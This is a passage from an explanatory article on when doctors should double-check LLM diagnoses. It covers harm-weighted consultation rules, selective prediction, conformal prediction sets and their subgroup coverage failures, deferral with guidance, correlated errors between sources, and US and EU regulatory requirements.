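A single value of L can be misleading when some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose the man with chest pain has a 97% chance of a pulmonary embolism, 2% of a heart attack and 1% of a torn aorta. Treating him for an embolism does 10 units of harm if he has had a heart attack and 500 if his aorta is torn. The expected harm is 0.02 × 10 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.2 units, so a source that catches 60% of errors would prevent about 3.1 units. The doctor should consult it even though 97% is above the earlier cut-off, almost entirely because of the 1% chance of a torn aorta.

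### Answering some cases and deferring the rest

In selective prediction, software gives the model's answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and sends the other cases to a person. Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers and usually the error rate among them. To choose a threshold, a hospital can plot the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered.

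The earlier invented example of 500 past cases, sorted by how many of a model's ten answers matched, gives four points on such a curve:

| Cases the software answers | Share answered | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 answers match | 52% | 12% |
| At least 8 match | 74% | 17% |
| At least 5 match | 92% | 23% |
| All cases | 100% | 27% |

If the score had no discrimination, the error rate would stay at 27% no matter how few cases the software answered. With perfect discrimination, the software could answer 73% of the cases without an error.

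The consultation rule sets the threshold, which the curve alone can't do. If an uncaught error causes 50 units of harm, the cut-off is 97%. Even unanimous answers are right only 88% of the time, so the hospital should then check every case, whatever the score. If an error causes 5 units of harm, the cut-off is 67%, so the software can answer when at least 8 answers match and defer the other 130 cases. Checking those 130 prevents about 213 units of harm at a cost of 130. Checking all 500 would prevent 405 units but cost 500, which is worse than checking none.

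The cases deferred to the doctor are also harder than the hospital's average. The model was right on only 45% of the 130 deferred cases, and some of them will be difficult for her as well. A cardiologist who catches 60% of the model's errors overall may catch a smaller share on hard cases, so a hospital should estimate d from cases that the software would defer.

### A set of diagnoses with a guaranteed hit rate

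Machcha and colleagues produced their sets of plausible answers with conformal prediction, which guarantees that, on average, a chosen share of the sets, such as 90%, will contain the right diagnosis. The method can use any score that ranks the diagnoses, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses. For each case, software computes

s = 1 − (probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis)

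and sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest. The 90th becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose own score is no higher than the threshold. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, his score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold, which puts the right diagnosis in the set.

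If the 90th score is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a man with a 60% probability of an embolism, 25% of a heart attack and 10% of a torn aorta, the set contains the embolism and the heart attack. It omits the torn aorta because the method doesn't account for harm. A doctor who treated the set as a list of everything worth ruling out could miss the most dangerous possibility, even though the guarantee holds.

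Machcha and colleagues found that larger sets went with lower accuracy on medical exam questions, so a large set could be a signal to defer. But Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, criticise researchers who accept all single-diagnosis sets as reliable, because the guarantee covers the average over all sets. If the guarantee permits 10 errors among 100 patients, and all 10 fall among the 50 who get a single diagnosis, those diagnoses are right only 80% of the time. In practice, single diagnoses are usually more accurate than the rest, but a hospital that wants a guaranteed accuracy for them should use a selective prediction method designed for that.

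Large sets can also be useless. If the only options are "disease" and "no disease", a set with both contains no information. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a study of cell samples from the cervix, reports a similar problem with more options. Its sets reliably included the right class but often included unlikely ones too.

### Why the guarantee can fail for a group of patients

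A 90% average can hide a much lower rate in a small group. In an example from Mehrtens and colleagues, 95% of a skin clinic's patients are white and 5% are black. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients, the average is 90.5% and the guarantee still holds. The team found the same kind of gap between diseases when it tested seven skin conditions. The average was on target, but the sets contained the right diagnosis more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma.

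In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the first day's notes on intensive-care patients with kidney failure and asked it 30 times whether each patient was at risk of dying in hospital. The prediction sets contained the actual outcome for 90.4% of patients, just above the 90% target, but the rate was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for those who survived.

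For that test, the researchers had used equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived. In the full group of 4,714 admissions, only 19.3% died. If the same two rates held there, the sets would contain the right outcome for about 85% of patients, well short of the target. So the guarantee can fail when a disease is more common or rarer than in the calibration cases, even if the model performs just as well on each kind of patient. It can also fail at a new hospital, as Mehrtens and colleagues found with tissue images from two other clinics. They restored the target rate by recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images.

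Setting a separate threshold for each group could address this. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) discusses this remedy for a case where coverage averages 89.5% but is only 85% for women. However, small groups may have too few past cases. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, using forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers that gave ranges of values instead of sets of diagnoses. Their model was not an LLM, but the same arithmetic applies. With n past patients, even a threshold set at the highest score covers a new patient only n/(n + 1) of the time, so nine patients give 90% coverage at best, and a 95% target needs at least 19.

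For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, one threshold for everyone covered 95.6% of visits in one cohort, just above the 95% target, while a separate threshold for that group covered only 57.8%. In other groups the common threshold did worse because the model's errors were unusually large, which more data would not have fixed. At least one of the two methods fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 checks. (The paper's abstract attributes all 57 to the common threshold, but its detailed results rule that out.) To address these shortfalls, the team kept a separate threshold for each group but calculated it from scores pooled across repeated splits of the data. Where a group was both small and hard to predict, they used the common threshold as a minimum. This closed nearly all the gaps but often made the ranges wider.

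A hospital that uses conformal sets should therefore check the hit rate separately for the groups it cares about, especially its sickest patients. Zhong and colleagues found that the hit rate fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points in groups with high clinical risk, but found no average shortfall in groups defined by age, sex, education or race.

### Deferring with guidance

When a system defers a case, the doctor often has to decide without any help from it, as Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) note in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*. They proposed that the machine offer guidance on every case, but the expert must still make every decision. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, combined deferral and guidance. Their system handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person,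 along with guidance.

The system reads radiologists' reports and decides whether each one describes a given disorder, such as a narrowed spinal canal. The LLM writes a probability, the main reason to think the disorder is present and the main reason to think it isn't. A small classifier computes another probability from the LLM's hidden states. Software turns a probability p̂ into a confidence:

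confidence = 2 × |p̂ − 0.5|

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 both give a confidence of 0.2. The system defers every case whose confidence is below a threshold that the hospital sets according to its workload and tolerance for risk.

The formula treats a missed disorder and a false alarm as equally harmful. A 10% chance of a dangerous disease could deserve a doctor's attention before a 50% chance of a minor one, but the consultation rule would send the minor one to the doctor first.

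Strong and colleagues tested the system on 540 questions from 100 spinal MRI reports, after training it on others from the same set. The LLM's written probabilities had a calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for the hidden-state classifier. The 0.01 overstates how well calibrated the classifier was, because about 95% of the answers were "no" and most of the score came from these easy cases. When the team gave more weight to the less common probabilities, the classifier's error rose to 0.08, still far below the 0.23 for the written probabilities. The LLM was small enough to run on the hospital's modest hardware, so patients' reports didn't have to leave the hospital.

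In the pilot, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 cases where the system's confidence was lowest. They saw examples of the LLM's work and its past performance, then answered each question on their own. If their answer matched the LLM's, they moved on. If it differed, they saw the guidance and could change their answer.

Every participant's accuracy improved with guidance, and guided participants were on average more accurate than the LLM alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the LLM was right, so they didn't simply defer to it. This is encouraging, especially since these were the cases where the LLM was weakest.

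The pilot doesn't show that the written reasons caused the improvement. The guidance appeared only after a disagreement, so its appearance alone was a cue to look again, and no comparison group got that cue without the reasons. The design also can't correct shared mistakes, because a participant who made the same error as the LLM saw no guidance. The participants interpreted a radiologist's report, which is easier than diagnosing a patient from symptoms and tests.

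### Which sources share the model's mistakes

The value of d depends on whether the second source tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Good measurements of this are scarce, so the comparison below relies mainly on where each source gets its information:

| Source | What it adds | How it can repeat the model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Further test | New facts about the patient | The doctor chooses a test for the model's diagnosis that can't show the alternatives |
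| Colleague | Experience of other patients, and perhaps a fresh examination | He hears the model's answer first, or relies on the same incomplete notes |
| Guideline | Criteria that experts have agreed on | The doctor opens the guideline for the wrong disease |
| Retrieved literature | Studies that the model may have forgotten or never learned | The same model writes the search and summarises the results |
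| Second model | A different set of learned parameters | It learned from much of the same text |

A further test is probably the most independent source, because its result doesn't come from medical text. However, a scan of only the lungs could still miss a torn aorta.

A doctor can use a guideline to correct a model's mistake about a treatment or a diagnostic criterion. A guideline is less help when the diagnosis itself is wrong. If the doctor looks up embolism because the model named it, she may find accurate advice on how to treat it even though the patient doesn't have it.

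Retrieval adds its own errors. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026) discusses Quicker, an LLM system that searches the literature and drafts guideline recommendations. In one dataset, its basic screening method kept only about 79% of the relevant studies, and only about 72% of the numbers the system extracted were correct. A doctor who checks a model's claim against a summary by the same model should therefore read the cited studies.

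Agreement from a second model is weaker evidence when the two models share errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on about one case, and an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If they share seven of their errors and give the same wrong answers, an answer they agree on is right only 93% of the time. With the 96.7% cut-off from the phone-call example, the doctor could act on the agreed answer in the first case but should still call the cardiologist in the second.

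Even a second model with many of the same faults can be worth consulting if the cost is low. With d = 0.3, L = 50 and a cost of 0.05, it is worth asking under the rule whenever the answer has less than a 99.7% chance of being right. If the two models disagree, that is a good reason to turn to a better source, but their agreement is weak reassurance, as the earlier work on comparing models from different companies also suggests.

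### Weak evidence or an unsure model

Zhang and Fu propose that Quicker report the certainty of the evidence alongside the model's confidence that it has extracted and combined that evidence correctly. Certainty would be rated under GRADE, a standard system that runs from high to very low. They want low model confidence to trigger deferral, since weak evidence doesn't by itself mean that the model has made a mistake.

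The two can differ in either direction, and the remedies differ too:

| | Model confident in its reading | Model unsure of its reading |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Use the recommendation, subject to the usual review | Reread the studies |
| Weak evidence | Accept that the studies leave the question open | Reread the studies, then expect some doubt to remain |

If a model correctly reports that only two small studies have tested a treatment, asking a colleague to repeat the search will probably not settle whether the treatment works. If ten large trials exist but the model may have mixed up their results, reading the trials for an hour could settle it. The same distinction applied to the earlier example of a 20% chance of pneumonia, which could be a well-supported estimate even though the patient's diagnosis was uncertain.

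Zhang and Fu wrote about guidelines and didn't test their proposal. They acknowledge that stated confidence is often poorly calibrated and suggest checking it against repeated answers, other models or the judgements of guideline panels. The separate figures would also need clear labels, or doctors may read the higher one as the chance that the recommendation is right.

### Naming the cause of doubt and the remedy

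Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, go further and propose that software state why it is uncertain and what would resolve the uncertainty. In their framework, the same 20% uncertainty can lead to five different responses:

| Situation | What the software does |
|---|---|
| An important result is missing | Asks for that result |
| The data are complete but patients vary | Advises against more tests |
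| A mistake would be very harmful | Defers to a person |
| The answer conflicts with hospital protocol | Withholds the answer, or alerts a senior clinician if following protocol looks risky |
| The trend over time is unclear | Suggests a later reassessment |

In one invented example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes and kidney disease arrives mildly confused. The software lists high blood sugar as the probable cause, but a blood panel is missing and nobody has downloaded the readings from his glucose monitor. It withholds its treatment recommendation and prompts the doctor to get both. This is much more useful than displaying "80% confident", because the doctor knows what to do next.

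Their condition for deferring to a person closely resembles the consultation rule:

uncertainty × clinical risk > safety threshold

If the uncertainty is 1 − p and the clinical risk is L, the consultation rule gives a threshold of c / d, which is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 units, in the phone-call example. Zikos and colleagues would let a specialist use a higher threshold than a junior doctor. That makes sense if a colleague is less likely to catch something the specialist missed, because a lower d raises the threshold.

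The advice against further testing is riskier. The software is meant to give it when the uncertainty is aleatory and no data are missing, but estimates of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty often rank cases in almost the same order, so the advice depends on the list of required data. The software will request a scan of the aorta if the list for chest pain includes one, but otherwise it could treat the man's symptoms as natural variation and discourage the test he needs.

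CURE-AI is a conceptual design, and Zikos and colleagues say its formulas are not meant for computing actual uncertainty. They say its central idea would need revision if clinicians who use it don't order fewer inappropriate tests or break fewer protocols than clinicians with standard AI systems.

### The cost of deferring too often

Zhang and Fu warn that a system that defers too readily can withhold sound recommendations and delay care. They want evaluations to count these cases as well as recommendations issued on weak evidence. A developer who reports only the errors that deferral prevented can always improve the figure by making the system defer more.

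Consulting can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let f be the chance that the second source does this when the model is right. The rule becomes

(1 − p) × d × L − p × f × L > c

With f = 0.02 and the other numbers from the phone-call example, the cut-off falls from 96.7% to 93.5%. With f = 0.05, consulting does more harm than good above about 92%, even if it has no other drawback. This risk matters more as models overtake doctors on tests of diagnostic skill, because a less accurate reviewer will probably overturn more right answers. The doctor can limit the harm by treating a disagreement as a reason to order a test instead of automatically accepting the reviewer's answer.

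Frequent consulting also causes delays. A cardiologist who gets 50 calls a day takes longer to get to each one, and patients who need him urgently wait behind those who don't. If he can take only 20 calls, the hospital should choose those with the largest (1 − p) × d × L, which are not always the ones with the lowest confidence. For example, if d is 0.6, an answer with 75% confidence and 5 units at stake gives 0.25 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.75, while an answer with 95% confidence and 50 units at stake gives 0.05 × 0.6 × 50 = 1.5 and should go first.

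### What regulators require

In the United States, software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. One is that it lets the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends telling the doctor:

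- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- which inputs it needs
- how it works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical validation
- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing inputs

None of these items is a calibrated probability that the answer is right. The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the review criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. An LLM intended for emergency chest pain would therefore probably count as a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients also counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk functions.

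A separate US requirement is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its known risks, training data and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule issued in October 2026, removes these "model cards", as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect in late December. Hospitals that want this information will then have to ask for it in their contracts.

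In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to describe a device's intended purpose, performance and remaining risks. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include most AI software for diagnosis. The instructions for these systems must cover accuracy, known limitations, human oversight and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of patients. These requirements will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.
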